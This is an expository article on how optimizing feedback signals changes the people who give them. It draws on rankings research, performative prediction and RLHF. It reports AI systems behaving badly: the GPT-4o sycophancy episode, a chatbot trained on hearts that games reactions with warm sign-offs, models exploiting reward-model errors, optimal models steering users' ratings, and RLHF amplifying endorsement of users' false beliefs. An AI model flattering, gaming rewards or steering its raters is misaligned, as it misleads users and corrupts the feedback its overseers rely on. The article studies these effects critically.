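# How optimizing a feedback signal changes the people who produce it

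## Reactive measurement and systems trained on human feedback

Reactivity is the tendency of people to change their behaviour because someone is measuring, observing or evaluating them. Psychologists first treated it as a nuisance in experiments, and sociologists later studied its effects in schools and public services. It matters for AI because companies train many systems on data from people, such as clicks for recommenders and ratings for chatbots. This data is the *feedback signal*, and the system learns to score well on it. The people who supply it, whether paid annotators or ordinary users, are the system's *raters*. Companies usually assume that the system does not affect what the signal measures. But if the system changes its raters, the signal changes too, and the next round of training starts from altered data.

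### Reactivity and Campbell's law

In a 1957 paper on the validity of experiments, the psychologist Donald Campbell called a measure "reactive" if it changes the thing it measures. Campbell and Stanley (1966), in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research*, described such a measure as "a stimulus to change rather than a passive record". In their example, a trial of a weight-control therapy, the first weigh-in may itself prompt people to lose weight. Similarly, people who take an intelligence test a second time score as much as three to five IQ points higher on average, with no teaching in between. An article in *The Psychologist* describes increasingly strong evidence that questionnaires sometimes change people's thoughts and feelings, though researchers still tend to assume they don't.

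The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, who studied how rankings affected American law schools, widened the idea. Kaidesoja (2022), in *A theoretical framework for explaining the paradox of university rankings*, quotes their definition, which covers any change of behaviour in reaction to being evaluated, observed or measured. People can react this way without an experimenter present, as long as they know they are being measured.

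Kaidesoja also points out that researchers in psychology try to control for reactivity because it threatens the validity of a measure, whereas in management it is often the reason for measuring at all. A hospital might publish its waiting times, for example, in the hope that staff will shorten them. In either field, the measure may no longer be valid afterwards, since the staff might shorten the recorded times by seeing patients sooner or just by starting the clock later.

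Campbell was pessimistic about this. The principle now named after him is that the more people rely on a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it and the more it will distort the process it was supposed to monitor. One of his examples came from Texarkana, where outside contractors taught disadvantaged children and were paid according to the children's gains on an achievement test. The contractors taught the answers to questions on the final test, which made the scores unreliable as evidence and some of the teaching worse.

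Michelson (2023), in *Reflexive Measurement*, separates measurements that change the phenomenon from those that change only the data about it. When someone lies to a pollster about a controversial politician, the survey is wrong but the person's opinion stays the same. Data can also be wrong because people don't respond. Before the 2020 US census, President Trump spoke repeatedly of adding a question about citizenship, and Michelson calculates that more than three times as many people of Hispanic origin failed to complete the census as in 2010. Michelson thinks the remarks were a likely cause. The census missed these people, but their ages and incomes did not change.

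Michelson counts a change as a reflexive effect only if it comes about through people's awareness of the research. If a researcher counting cars at a junction keeps stepping on the cable that powers the traffic lights, the traffic changes, but this is not a reflexive effect because the drivers don't know about the research. Systems that learn from feedback can affect people with or without such awareness. A user who knows that her ratings train a chatbot may rate with that in mind, which is reactivity in the strict sense. The chatbot's replies also influence users who have never thought about training, and the results of that influence still reach the training data.

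### How a system learns from clicks and comparisons

A simple recommender records what users click, fits a model that predicts clicks, and shows each user the items with the highest predicted chance of a click. More elaborate recommenders use reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method that adjusts a system's behaviour to increase a numerical reward. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, observe that the reward at each step is generally the user's engagement at that step, such as a click. That engagement depends on the user's preferences, beliefs and moods at the time, which earlier recommendations may have influenced.

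Developers of chatbots commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe three stages:

1. Developers take a language model that already predicts text and fine-tune it on examples of good answers.
2. They show annotators two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. People find this much easier than writing an ideal answer. The developers then fit a second model, the *reward model*, which gives any answer a single score and predicts from the scores which answer people will prefer.
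3. They use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that its answers earn higher scores. A penalty keeps it close to the fine-tuned version, because a model that strays too far can exploit the reward model's mistakes.

The usual link between scores and choices in the second stage is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If answer A has score *a* and answer B has score *b*, then

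P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b)))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference between the scores. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula gives about 0.73, so about 73 raters in 100 should choose A. Scores of 12 and 11 give the same prediction, so comparisons can determine only the differences between scores.

In training, developers do this calculation in reverse, starting with the choices and finding the scores that make them most probable. If 73 in 100 raters choose answer A, the best-fitting gap between the two answers' scores is about 1. Suppose that six months later 88 in 100 choose A, although neither answer has changed. A reward model fitted to the new choices puts the gap at about 2. The raters changed, but the formula has no term for raters, so the whole change appears in the answers' scores.

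The formula assumes that people's preferences are stable. Liu and colleagues treat feedback as a noisy, partial observation of an underlying utility function, meaning a scale of how good the rater really considers each answer. Ordinary noise does little harm because errors in opposite directions cancel over many answers, but a shift in the scale itself does not cancel. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, trace the assumption of a stable reward to the settings for which engineers designed reinforcement learning, where the same action in the same state always returns the same value. They point out that human preferences change constantly with experience. Some preferences may not exist until the question is asked, because people form them while answering.

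The assumption is probably harmless for some purposes. If annotators compare one batch of answers over a few weeks and never use the finished system, their standards have little time to change and the system cannot influence them. The assumption is much less safe when the raters are the system's own daily users.

That arrangement is already in commercial use. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a version of Meta's chatbot partly on the heart reactions that users leave on its replies. Their reward model predicts the chance that a reply will get a heart, since there are no pairs of answers to compare. They combined this score with separate scores for helpfulness and safety, then randomly assigned live users to different versions. The version with the heaviest weight on hearts got 28% more of them than the version that gave hearts no weight.

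### Four changes behind one rise in approval

Imagine a chatbot that comments on people's writing. Each reply has a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down button, and the company retrains the chatbot on the ratings every month. The share of thumbs-up ratings rises from 60% in January to 70% in June.

The chatbot may have improved, perhaps by catching weak arguments that it used to miss. If so, an experienced editor who compared the January and June comments without knowing which were which should find the June ones better. But there are also four ways the approval rate could reach 70% with comments no better than January's.

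A user may still find the comments thin but press thumbs-up because a thumbs-down opens a form for giving reasons. This is a *reporting change* because her rating has changed but her judgment of the comments has not.

Or she may want accurate criticism as much as ever, but after months of fluent, confident comments she has stopped checking them. She now rates a comment as sound when in January she would have caught its mistake. This is a *judgement change*, because she wants the same thing but assesses comments differently.

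A *preference change* is deeper because it alters what the user wants. For example, a user who came for blunt criticism gradually comes to like encouragement. He can tell that the comments are soft, and he now wants them that way.

In a *population change*, the average approval rate shifts because the mix of raters changes, even though no individual rater has changed. Suppose that in January half the ratings came from people who wanted blunt criticism and approved of 40% of the replies, and half came from people who wanted encouragement and approved of 80%. The average approval rate was 60%. By June, many people in the first group have stopped using the chatbot, and that group supplies only a quarter of the ratings. The average has risen to 70%, although each group approves as often as before.

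The company and the training process receive the same ten points in every case, but the effect on users differs. A reporting change leaves their real opinions intact, so a better form might recover them. After a preference change, even an honest answer describes a taste that the chatbot may have helped to produce.

Judgement and preference are the hardest pair to tell apart. Carroll and colleagues don't separate them, but group preferences, beliefs and emotions into one "cognitive state", which suits their mathematics. Health researchers make finer distinctions, because patients who rate their quality of life before and after treatment may not mean the same thing by the same number, a problem called response shift. The review *Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures* lists three forms of it. Recalibration, a change in the respondent's internal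 standards, is close to a judgement change. Reprioritization, a change in how much each part of life matters to the respondent, is close to a preference change. Reconceptualization, a change in what the respondent understands "quality of life" to mean, has elements of both.

A change in raters can also hide an improvement, as in the case that gave response shift its name. *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* describes a 1979 study by Howard and colleagues of a programme meant to make people less dogmatic. Participants rated themselves as more dogmatic after the programme than before it, yet in interviews they called it beneficial. Howard and colleagues suggested that the participants' standards for dogmatism had changed. So a flat approval rate for the writing chatbot would not prove that its users had stayed the same.

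Another possibility to set aside is that approval rises without the raters changing or the system improving. Han and colleagues found that users often left a heart to close a conversation warmly, and that a model trained too hard on hearts began to produce endings like "Bye! Sending Love!". Such endings could earn hearts without changing the users, because they already had the habit of leaving hearts when they said goodbye.

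Something similar may explain why ChatGPT became sycophantic after an update in April 2025. The model flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses, which led OpenAI to begin withdrawing the update within days. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A later and fuller account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), adds that the update had introduced a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The small group of users who tried the model before launch seemed to like it, though some expert testers had felt that its behaviour was slightly off. The episode is good evidence that people can approve of poor answers, but it doesn't show that anybody's judgement or taste had shifted, since agreeable answers may have pleased these users all along.

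Comparing versions on randomly assigned users, as Meta did, shows that the version caused the difference in approval, but not how. A change in who reacts is a particular worry when few people do. Only about 0.1% of messages from Meta's chatbot receive a heart, so at that rate a 28% rise is about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages. These could come from better replies or from a few enthusiasts who had never reacted before.

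### The rater as the measuring instrument

Most of what social scientists know about reactivity outside the laboratory comes from rankings and performance targets, but the comparison with AI training is limited. A ranked school reacts to being scored by changing itself or its paperwork to score better. In AI training, the chatbot is scored and the rater is the measuring instrument, so a change in the rater changes every later measurement.

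Campbell and Stanley called this "instrument decay", and they compared human observers to a spring scale that stretches with use. Someone who marks one set of essays before a course and another after it may have become stricter or more tired in the meantime, so they suggested shuffling the two sets together and hiding which came first. They listed the loss of participants separately, as "experimental mortality", which corresponds to population change. In their examples, the marker tires or learns for reasons unrelated to the essays. When a system is trained on human feedback, its outputs can also change the people rating them, and training favours whatever raises the ratings.

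If every rater drifted by the same amount, a statistician could estimate the drift and subtract it. Michelson accepts that this correction may be reasonable in many settings, but points out that it can fix only a shift in the average. When some groups disappear from the data, or some raters shift a lot and others not at all, the distribution of answers can change shape, and subtracting a constant will not restore it.

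What raters can express also depends on the design of the feedback interface. An *affordance* is what the design of an object or interface makes easy, hard or impossible for its user. Kaidesoja takes this idea from the psychologist James Gibson and applies it to published league tables. In Meta's chatbot, a user leaves a heart by pressing and holding a reply. This makes affection easy to record, but she can't use the same gesture to report that the reply was both charming and wrong.

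## How rankings changed the schools and people they measured

*U.S. News & World Report* has ranked American law schools every year since 1990, and applicants follow its list far more closely than any other. Espeland and Sauder, the sociologists who broadened the idea of reactivity, studied how the schools responded and published their main results in 2007 as *Rankings and Reactivity*. The ranking resembles AI training in that much of a school's score comes from a survey of academics, lawyers and judges, who can read last year's ranking before they answer.

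### The study and the ranking formula

Espeland and Sauder relied mainly on 136 interviews with administrators and professors at law schools of varied rank. They also used admissions statistics and, for a later book, interviewed applicants and read their online discussion boards. In *Islands of Qualities in an Ocean of Quantification* (2021), a conversation between Ossandón, Espeland and Sauder, Espeland recalls that rankings appealed to her as a subject because they were still new enough that people with long careers could describe a law school before and after them.

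Interviews like these can show how an effect comes about, since a dean can explain why she moved money from one budget to another, but not how large the effect is or what the school would have done without a ranking. Interviewees may remember the earlier period selectively, and a dean whose school has dropped has a motive to blame the ranking. Espeland also mentions that several people admired the project but would not let the researchers into their own schools, so the sample leaves out some of the most nervous schools. Statistical studies of the same ranking are better for estimating the size of the effects.

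Kaidesoja gives the 2014 formula. Reputation counted for 40% of a school's score (25% from academics and 15% from practising lawyers and judges), the selectivity of admissions for 25%, graduates' success in finding jobs for 20%, and faculty resources for 15%. The magazine standardized the indicators, none of which measured the quality of teaching, added them up with these weights and rescaled the totals to a maximum of 100.

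### Self-fulfilling prophecy

Espeland and Sauder attribute much of what they found to two mechanisms, self-fulfilling prophecy and commensuration. In a self-fulfilling prophecy, people react to a measure in ways that make it come true. Suppose two law schools are equally good, but a quirk in the data puts one of them five places higher. More applicants with high test scores choose the higher-ranked school. Its median score on the Law School Admission Test (LSAT) rises, and because the formula counts LSAT scores, the school does better in the next ranking too. The dean of the lower-ranked school moves money towards whatever the formula counts, so both schools come to look more like what the ranking measures.

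The first step, from rank to applications, has good statistical support. Stake and Alexeev's *Who Responds to U.S. News & World Report's Law School Rankings?* (2015) describes a study by Sauder and Lancaster covering 1993 to 2003, which found that rising one place within the top 50 went with 19 more applications and a slightly higher share of accepted students enrolling. Using data up to 2013, Stake and Alexeev estimate that a school whose overall score rises by 17 points, about one standard deviation, gains about one point in median LSAT the following year and about two and a half points over five years.

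They are careful about crediting a higher rank with attracting better students, because a single event could cause both. If a donor makes a huge gift in the summer, after most students have chosen a school but before the autumn reputation survey, the gift could raise the school's rank in the spring and attract better students the next autumn. In the data, it would look as if the ranking had attracted them.

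Stake and Alexeev found no sign that employers respond to rankings in the salaries they pay graduates or the number they hire. So rankings become self-fulfilling through applicants and survey respondents, but apparently much less through employers.

### A survey of people who have read the ranking

FindLaw reports that for the academic half of its reputation survey, the magazine asked four people at every accredited law school to score every law school in the country from 1 to 5. They were the dean, the academic dean, the head of the hiring committee and the most recently tenured professor. The magazine gave them no information about the schools and told them to leave out any they didn't know well enough. There are about 200 law schools, so nobody can know them all in detail. Kaidesoja, following Espeland and Sauder, describes respondents who used the previous ranking to score schools they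 knew little about. The magazine then used their scores in the next ranking.

Stake calls this the "echo effect", because respondents to the magazine's autumn survey repeat the ranking it published in the spring. To test for it, Stake and Alexeev predicted each school's reputation score from its reputation the year before and its overall score in the last ranking. If respondents ignored the ranking, the overall score should not improve the prediction, but it did for both academics and lawyers. The effect was clear among the 96 schools that had never reached the top 40, but not statistically significant among the 52 that had. The method is unreliable for so small a group, but academics may also rely less on the magazine when they rate famous schools, because they know more about them.

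The respondents might have been reacting to the quality of a school's students, since the magazine prints LSAT figures on the same page. But when Stake and Alexeev included both numbers in the prediction, only the overall score mattered.

The yearly effect is small, but it accumulates. In the estimate for all schools, about 0.64 of any change in a school's academic reputation carries over to the next year, and each extra point of overall score adds 0.007. Suppose a school gains six points and keeps them. Its reputation rises by 0.042 in the first year. In the second year it keeps 0.64 of that rise and gains another 0.042, for a total of about 0.07. By the fourth year the total is close to 0.1. Stake and Alexeev calculate that a rise from 2.3 to 2.4 on the five-point reputation scale could move a school five places.

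An extreme example of theirs shows what an echo does to the information in a ranking. Magazine A ranks schools only by how many graduates find jobs. Magazine B gives jobs a weight of 10% and splits the other 90% between three surveys of reputation. B's list looks far better informed, and at first it is. But if B becomes so influential that all three groups simply repeat its last ranking, then

new score = 0.9 × last year's score + 0.1 × jobs score

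Suppose a school's jobs score rises by ten points and stays there. B's score for the school rises by one point in the first year, by five after about seven years, and eventually by the full ten. B ends up with exactly the same information as A, but later. Readers trust B more because it seems to rest on four sources. Stake and Alexeev found no factor that was a complete echo, so the real ranking is somewhere between these two cases.

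When U.S. News first ranked colleges in 1983, it ranked them only by reputation, and Oberlin College came fifth among liberal arts colleges. In 1988 the magazine added statistics on which Oberlin did less well, and the college fell out of the top ten. Bastedo and Bowman (2009), in *The U.S. News & World Report College Rankings*, point out that Oberlin's reputation among other colleges then fell towards its new rank, although the college had changed little.

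Bastedo and Bowman tested whether this was general, using the 25 top universities and 25 top liberal arts colleges of 1989. A college's rank in 1989 predicted what the leaders of other colleges thought of it in 2006, even after allowing for its reputation in 1989 and for later changes in its graduation rates, selectivity and resources. Among liberal arts colleges, a rank one standard deviation better in 1989 went with a reputation about half a standard deviation better in 2006. Among universities, the difference in reputation was about a fifth of a standard deviation. If rank and reputation were two measures of the same quality, early reputation should also have predicted later rank, but it didn't. Fifty colleges are a small sample, though, and the controls cover only what the magazine recorded.

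The influence was strongest in the early years, and ranks in 2000 did not predict reputations in 2006. Bowman and Bastedo's *Anchoring effects in world university rankings* (2010) found the same pattern in a new international ranking by the *Times Higher Education Supplement*. The ranking's first edition influenced the reputation surveys that followed, but its second had no detectable effect on the third year's survey. Bowman and Bastedo attribute this to anchoring, people's tendency to judge by reference to the first number they see. Anchoring would also fit the law school results. U.S. News did not give exact ranks beyond the top 50 until 2003, so many of the lower schools were newly ranked when Stake and Alexeev found respondents following the magazine.

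Not everyone accepts that the survey is compromised. Robert Morse of U.S. News told Inside Higher Ed that reputations are stable because colleges change slowly, and that the colleges with the best reputations also have the best graduation and admissions data. The ABA Journal's *Jockeying for position by law schools predated US News rankings* reports on an article by three law professors who found little movement between the broad levels of the law school hierarchy since the 1920s. This stability is a good reason to doubt that the magazine created the hierarchy, but it is weaker evidence that respondents don't copy last year's ranking, since copying would also keep the order stable.

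In the terms used for the writing chatbot, most of the echo looks like judgement change. A professor who sees an unfamiliar school rise ten places may sincerely think better of it. But some respondents may have reasons to misreport their opinions. Tipping the Scales' *Numbers Drop For Third Straight Year* describes an analysis by Robert Jones, who followed the academic reputation of 172 law schools over 18 years. The average score peaked at 2.630 in 1998 and later fell, whereas ratings in online marketplaces tend to creep upwards. Respondents may have become stricter, they may have marked down their rivals (a reporting change), or different people may have filled in the survey. The schools may also have declined, and the average alone cannot show which explanation is right.

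### Commensuration and the league table

Commensuration means putting different things on a common scale so that people can compare them by number. Before the ranking, one law school might have been known for training public defenders and another for supplying large firms. The magazine scored both with the same formula and made them compete for the same ranks, since one school can rise only if another falls.

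Espeland and Sauder, in *Rating the Rankings*, note that a difference of one-tenth of a point on a single criterion can change a school's rank, or even the tier in which the magazine places it. Administrators know that such differences may be meaningless, but also that students and legislators will act on them. Bastedo and Bowman found that colleges in the second or third tier in 1992 still had lower reputations in 2000 than similar colleges that started in the first tier, even after accounting for their 1992 reputations and changes in quality. Bowman and Bastedo (2009), in *Getting on the Front Page*, found that colleges that moved onto the magazine's front page got a substantial boost in the next year's admissions.

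Kaidesoja argues that readers take these differences so seriously partly because of what the published table lets them do. They can compare any two schools in seconds, see whether a school's rank has changed since last year and send the result to a friend. An applicant faced with 200 law school websites, most of them marketing, can rely on the table for part of her decision instead of gathering the facts herself or deciding what she means by a good school.

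The other part of Kaidesoja's answer is that people may read a university ranking as they would a football league table. In a football league, everyone accepts the points system, only one team can finish first, and a team that climbs has been winning matches. Readers carry these assumptions over to universities, but a school can climb because the magazine has changed its formula, and many schools can be excellent at once. Kaidesoja offers this as a hypothesis. Interviews and surveys show that applicants use rankings to draw up shortlists, but they don't show that the football metaphor is the reason.

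### Money, work and gaming

Espeland and Sauder found that the ranking changed how schools spent money. Many law schools spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on glossy brochures for the people most likely to fill in the reputation survey. Administrators said that the money would have done more good as scholarships or salaries, but that they didn't dare stop. Most admitted they hardly read the brochures other schools sent them, and one dean put them straight into the recycling. Schools also moved scholarship money from students who needed it to students with high test scores.

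The ranking also changed people's jobs. Career offices had once spent most of their time advising students and talking to employers. Now their staff had to track down every graduate and record who had a job. Some felt a conflict of interest when a student asked whether to wait for a better offer, because a student who waited might count as unemployed on the day the school reported its figures. Sauder recalls that some staff knew colleagues who had lost their jobs because their numbers were too low.

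Gaming means improving the numbers without improving what they are supposed to measure. One college offered new graduates a $5 sandwich voucher if they donated $1, because U.S. News counts the share of alumni who give. Some law schools moved students with low test scores into part-time programmes to make the full-time class look stronger. Others briefly hired their own unemployed graduates around the date of the jobs count. Kaidesoja calls the method behind these tactics reverse engineering, in which administrators analyse the ranking formula to find the easiest way to raise each component. *Student Quality as Measured by LSAT Scores*, a study of law school admissions in the rankings era, found that two well-known tactics for raising the median LSAT appear to work.

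Schools gain more from gaming a ranking when earlier rankings affect later ones. Stake and Alexeev imagine a school that admits a smaller class for one year and so raises its median LSAT from 160 to 164. Its rank improves, which attracts stronger applicants the next year. The school can then return to its old class size and keep part of the gain. If no factor in the ranking depended on earlier rankings, the gain would disappear as soon as the school returned to its old class size.

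### Stated and measured effects

Public measures affect individual professionals as well as organizations. New York publishes scorecards showing the death rates of heart doctors' patients. In a survey of the state's cardiologists, 79% said the scorecards had affected their treatment decisions. The danger is that a doctor will withhold a procedure from a very sick patient who might benefit from it, because the patient's death would count against the doctor.

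The 79% figure is based on doctors' own reports and includes both those who hesitated once and those who regularly turn patients away, so it doesn't show how many patients went without treatment. Doctors who think the scorecards are unfair may also overstate the harm. Measuring the effect would require comparing what happened to similar patients with and without public scorecards.

People can also understate how much rankings affect them. Many college leaders call the U.S. News rankings shallow or misleading, yet Bastedo and Bowman found that the leaders' own ratings of other colleges followed the rankings. The leaders might well have denied this if asked. Law school applicants' accounts match the data, since most say they consult rankings and enrolment figures move as one would expect if they do.

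### The boycott and the case for rankings

Kaidesoja reports that when some law schools refused to supply data in the early years of the rankings, U.S. News filled the gaps with its own low estimates, and almost all of the schools eventually gave in. Espeland argues that they did so because deans could not control who applied or where applicants chose to go, so as long as applicants read the ranking, a school that refused to take part hurt only itself.

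A larger boycott began in November 2022, when Yale and Harvard announced that their law schools would stop submitting data, and dozens of other schools followed. The magazine kept ranking them from public records but changed its formula. In the 2023 edition, it cut the weight of the two reputation surveys from 40% to 25% and raised the combined weight of graduates' employment and their results on the bar exam, the licensing test for lawyers, to more than half.

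The lower weight on reputation should weaken the echo, and Stake and Alexeev had found no echo in bar exam results. But they also argue that when a ranking depends heavily on a few independent measures, schools have more reason to concentrate on those measures and game them. A school can raise its bar results by teaching its students more law or by no longer admitting students who might fail.

It is unclear how much influence the ranking still has. Above the Law's *Students Just Don't Care About U.S. News Law School Rankings Anymore* (2024) reports on a study suggesting that the ranking matters less to applicants than it used to. If so, the most important link in the self-fulfilling prophecy has weakened. The problem with reputation surveys remains, however. In a review of international university rankings, the research organization NORC (2025) still describes such surveys as self-reinforcing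 and open to anchoring, though it assesses how the surveys work and does not provide a new measurement of the effect.

Rankings have a serious defence. A law degree is expensive, most applicants have no first-hand knowledge of the schools, and the schools' own publicity is not neutral. Supporters also argue that public comparison makes schools answerable to outsiders and shows them where they are weak. Espeland and Sauder accept that the information is valuable and hard to get elsewhere. Some of the schools' responses may also be real improvements, as when a career office finds work for graduates it would once have lost track of.

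Whether an applicant is wise to follow the ranking depends partly on employers. Kaidesoja argues that following it can be reasonable, even if it measures teaching poorly, if prestigious law firms treat rank as quality. Stake and Alexeev found no response from employers, which counts against this. But they studied the effects of changes in rank, and a degree from Yale could still be worth more than one from a little-known school even if no employer notices a move from 60th to 55th place.

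### From law schools to AI raters

Of these mechanisms, the echo carries over best to chatbots. A user who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar legal question and then rates the answer is much like a dean who scores a school she has never visited. Both have little to go on except what they have already read, in the chatbot's answers or in past rankings. If the results from rankings apply, a chatbot should influence its raters most on subjects they know least about, and perhaps especially when they first start using it. A study that recruited only long-standing users could then miss the change, because it would have happened before the study began.

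Commensuration partly carries over to AI training. A reward model puts a blunt, accurate reply and a warm, vague one on the same scale, much as the magazine did with the two law schools. But users don't usually see these scores, and no league table makes them anxious about a tenth of a point. Small gaps still matter because training can repeatedly push a model towards the higher-scoring kind of answer.

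Most of the gaming has no equivalent among raters, because training scores the chatbot rather than the raters. The closest parallel to the sandwich vouchers is a model that exploits mistakes in its reward model. Law deans score other schools while other deans score theirs, so unlike ordinary chatbot users, they have a reason to mark down competitors.

The ranking is a milder case than AI training in one respect. The editors of U.S. News choose the formula by hand and publish one list for everybody. They don't adjust the formula to find the order that will most impress next year's survey respondents. The list's influence on those respondents is a side effect, whereas training on users' ratings favours whatever raises the ratings, which can include influencing the users.

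## How retraining on altered answers keeps a drift going

The law school ranking influenced a survey that fed into the next ranking, and a similar loop can arise whenever a company retrains a model on data the model has affected. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) analyzes such loops mathematically. In one of its examples, a bank predicts that a borrower is likely to default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

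In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that any influential economic forecast would change the economy and so make itself wrong. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also called *Performative Prediction*, describe how three economists replied in 1954 that at least one forecast will still come true after publication if the outcome varies smoothly with the forecast. But a forecast can come true because people moved towards it, so accuracy is poor evidence that a system hasn't changed its raters.

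### Stable and optimal models

Most machine learning theory assumes that the data come from a fixed source. Perdomo and colleagues let the source depend on the model. They write θ for the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, and D(θ) for the distribution of data that people produce while that model is in use. A loss function measures how wrong each prediction is. The *performative risk* of a model is its average loss on the data it gives rise to:

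PR(θ) = average loss of θ on data from D(θ)

A model is *performatively stable* if, on the data that results from its own deployment, no other model would have a lower average loss. Retraining a stable model on that data gives the same model back. A *performatively optimal* model has the lowest performative risk, which is a model's average loss on the data that its own deployment would produce.

Whether repeated retraining reaches a stable model depends on three quantities. The sensitivity, ε, limits how far the data can move for each unit of change in the model. The second quantity, γ, describes how sharply the loss curves upwards around its minimum, and the third, β, how strongly a change in the data can alter the slope of the loss. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable model if

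ε < γ/β

Each round then multiplies the remaining distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ, which is less than 1.

### A drift that leaves no error behind

Suppose a website displays a predicted rating next to each film and then asks users for their own rating, on a scale from 0 to 10. Users not influenced by the site give one film an average rating of 2. Displaying a prediction of θ moves that average to 2 + 0.5θ. The site retrains by minimizing squared error, so its next prediction is the average of the latest ratings.

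If the site first displays 0, the average rating is 2, which becomes the new prediction. Displaying 2 raises the average to 3. The next predictions are 3.5 and 3.75, and they approach 4, where the prediction stops changing because 2 + 0.5 × 4 = 4.

The prediction now matches the average rating exactly. An engineer who checked the model against fresh ratings would find no bias, although the ratings are twice what they would have been without the display. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers because the data collected there never contradict the model.

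With squared error, γ and β are equal, so retraining converges when ε is below 1. Here ε is 0.5, and each round halves the distance to 4. If the display moved ratings one for one, so that the average was 2 + θ, each retraining would add 2 points until the ratings reached the top of the scale. Retraining can also alternate between two predictions forever. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is 1 when the prediction is below one half and 0 otherwise, so each retraining switches the prediction between 1 and 0.

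The website fits its model to the latest data as well as possible each time it retrains. The ratings drift upward as a by-product, although nobody at the website has tried to raise them.

### When moving people lowers the loss

So far the spread of the ratings has not mattered. Now suppose that a higher displayed prediction also makes users agree with one another more, so that the variance of their ratings is 4 − 0.5θ. The best single prediction for any set of ratings is still their average, so retraining leads to 4 as before. But the expected loss has two parts, the squared gap between the prediction and the average, and the variance:

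PR(θ) = (2 − 0.5θ)² + (4 − 0.5θ)

A prediction of 4 matches the average rating, so the loss is just the variance, which is 2. With a prediction of 5, the average rating is 4.5, so the squared gap is 0.25, but the variance falls to 1.5. The loss is then 1.75, the lowest possible. The optimal prediction is slightly off the average because it shifts users' ratings in a way that makes them easier to predict.

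Ordinary retraining would never choose 5. On the ratings collected while the site displays 4, a prediction of 5 has a loss of 3, compared with 2 for a prediction of 4. It does better only after the site has displayed it and the users have moved. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call fitting the current data *learning* and moving the data to where the loss is lower *steering*. *Performative Power* (2022) made the same distinction earlier. In the example, switching from 4 to 5 raises the loss on the current data by 1 point, and steering then lowers the loss by 1.25.

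*On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables* (Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues, 2025) found the same trade-off in forecasts of yes-or-no outcomes. Suppose an event would happen 60% of the time, but the published forecast has half the weight in determining how often it actually happens. In the paper's model, an honest forecast of 60% leaves the rate at 60% and has an average squared error of 0.24. A forecast of 100% raises the rate to 80% and lowers the error to 0.20. The 100% forecast is much less honest, but it has the lowest performative risk of any possible forecast.

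When Tsoy and colleagues let people react only after the forecast was scored, the best forecast was honest if one round counted and biased if two did. Any change that a system's behaviour causes in its data is an *auto-induced distributional shift*. But only some training objectives have an *influence incentive*, meaning that every best-scoring policy changes the rater.

Optimal models aren't necessarily manipulative, and stable ones can be harmful too. The stable prediction of 4, for example, has already doubled the ratings. Stability doesn't guarantee good predictions either. Perdomo and colleagues proved that stable and optimal models are close when people respond weakly, but *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case where people respond more strongly and retraining converges to the model with the highest performative risk.

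### Five places where the loop can close

D(θ) shows that the data have changed, but not why. Users of the film site might have come to like the film, or they might have copied the number on the screen. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) reviews 27 papers and sorts feedback loops into five types, according to which part of the process a system's decision affects.

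| Loop | What the decision affects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who takes part | People with an unfamiliar accent give up on a voice assistant |
| Individual | The person | News recommendations shift a reader's opinions |
| Feature | The record of the person | Viewing time depends on what the system offered |
| Outcome | The result, before anyone records it | A high interest rate causes a default |
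| Model | Which cases enter the training data | An employer learns only about the applicants it hired |

The sampling loop is a population change, and the individual loop covers changes in preference and probably in judgement. A reporting change has no exact counterpart, but it most resembles what Pagan and colleagues call an adversarial feature loop. In that loop, people change what the system can observe about them to get a better decision, as when a student prepares for an admissions test without becoming better qualified.

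A feedback loop can have a strong effect by changing who is sampled, even if nobody changes their mind. In one simulation, a platform with 1,000 users recommends an item to those it expects to be interested, and everyone else leaves. New users tend to resemble those who remain. The less interested group shrank from 504 members to 89 over 10,000 steps. The simulation's rules make a decline like this likely, so it illustrates the mechanism but is weak evidence of how fast a real platform would lose people. *Evolutionary Prediction Games* (2025) analyzes a more general case, in which the mix of groups shifts according to how accurate the model is for each.

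The model loop matters for chatbots because users can rate only the replies they see. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that when a system observes outcomes only for the cases it has accepted, retraining on them may no longer be guaranteed to reach a stable model.

### From shifted labels to a trained chatbot

On the film site, a one-point rise in the average rating raises the next prediction by one point. In RLHF, a change in the raters passes through a reward model and then reinforcement learning, which can enlarge it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses this for replies that endorse a false belief the user has stated or implied.

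Their starting point is a standard result about reinforcement learning with a penalty for straying from the original model. If training finds the exact optimum, then

new probability of a reply ∝ old probability × e^(k × reward score)

where k is larger when the penalty is weaker. Shapira and colleagues proved that a behaviour becomes more common exactly when, among the original model's replies, it goes together with a higher value of e^(k × reward score).

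A simplified example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the original model endorses a user's mistake in 20% of its replies and corrects it in the rest. Raters choose the endorsement over the correction 60% of the time, and all replies of the same kind are equally good. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, endorsements score about 0.41 higher than corrections. Training then raises the share of endorsements from 20% to 27% if k = 1, and to 65% if k = 5.

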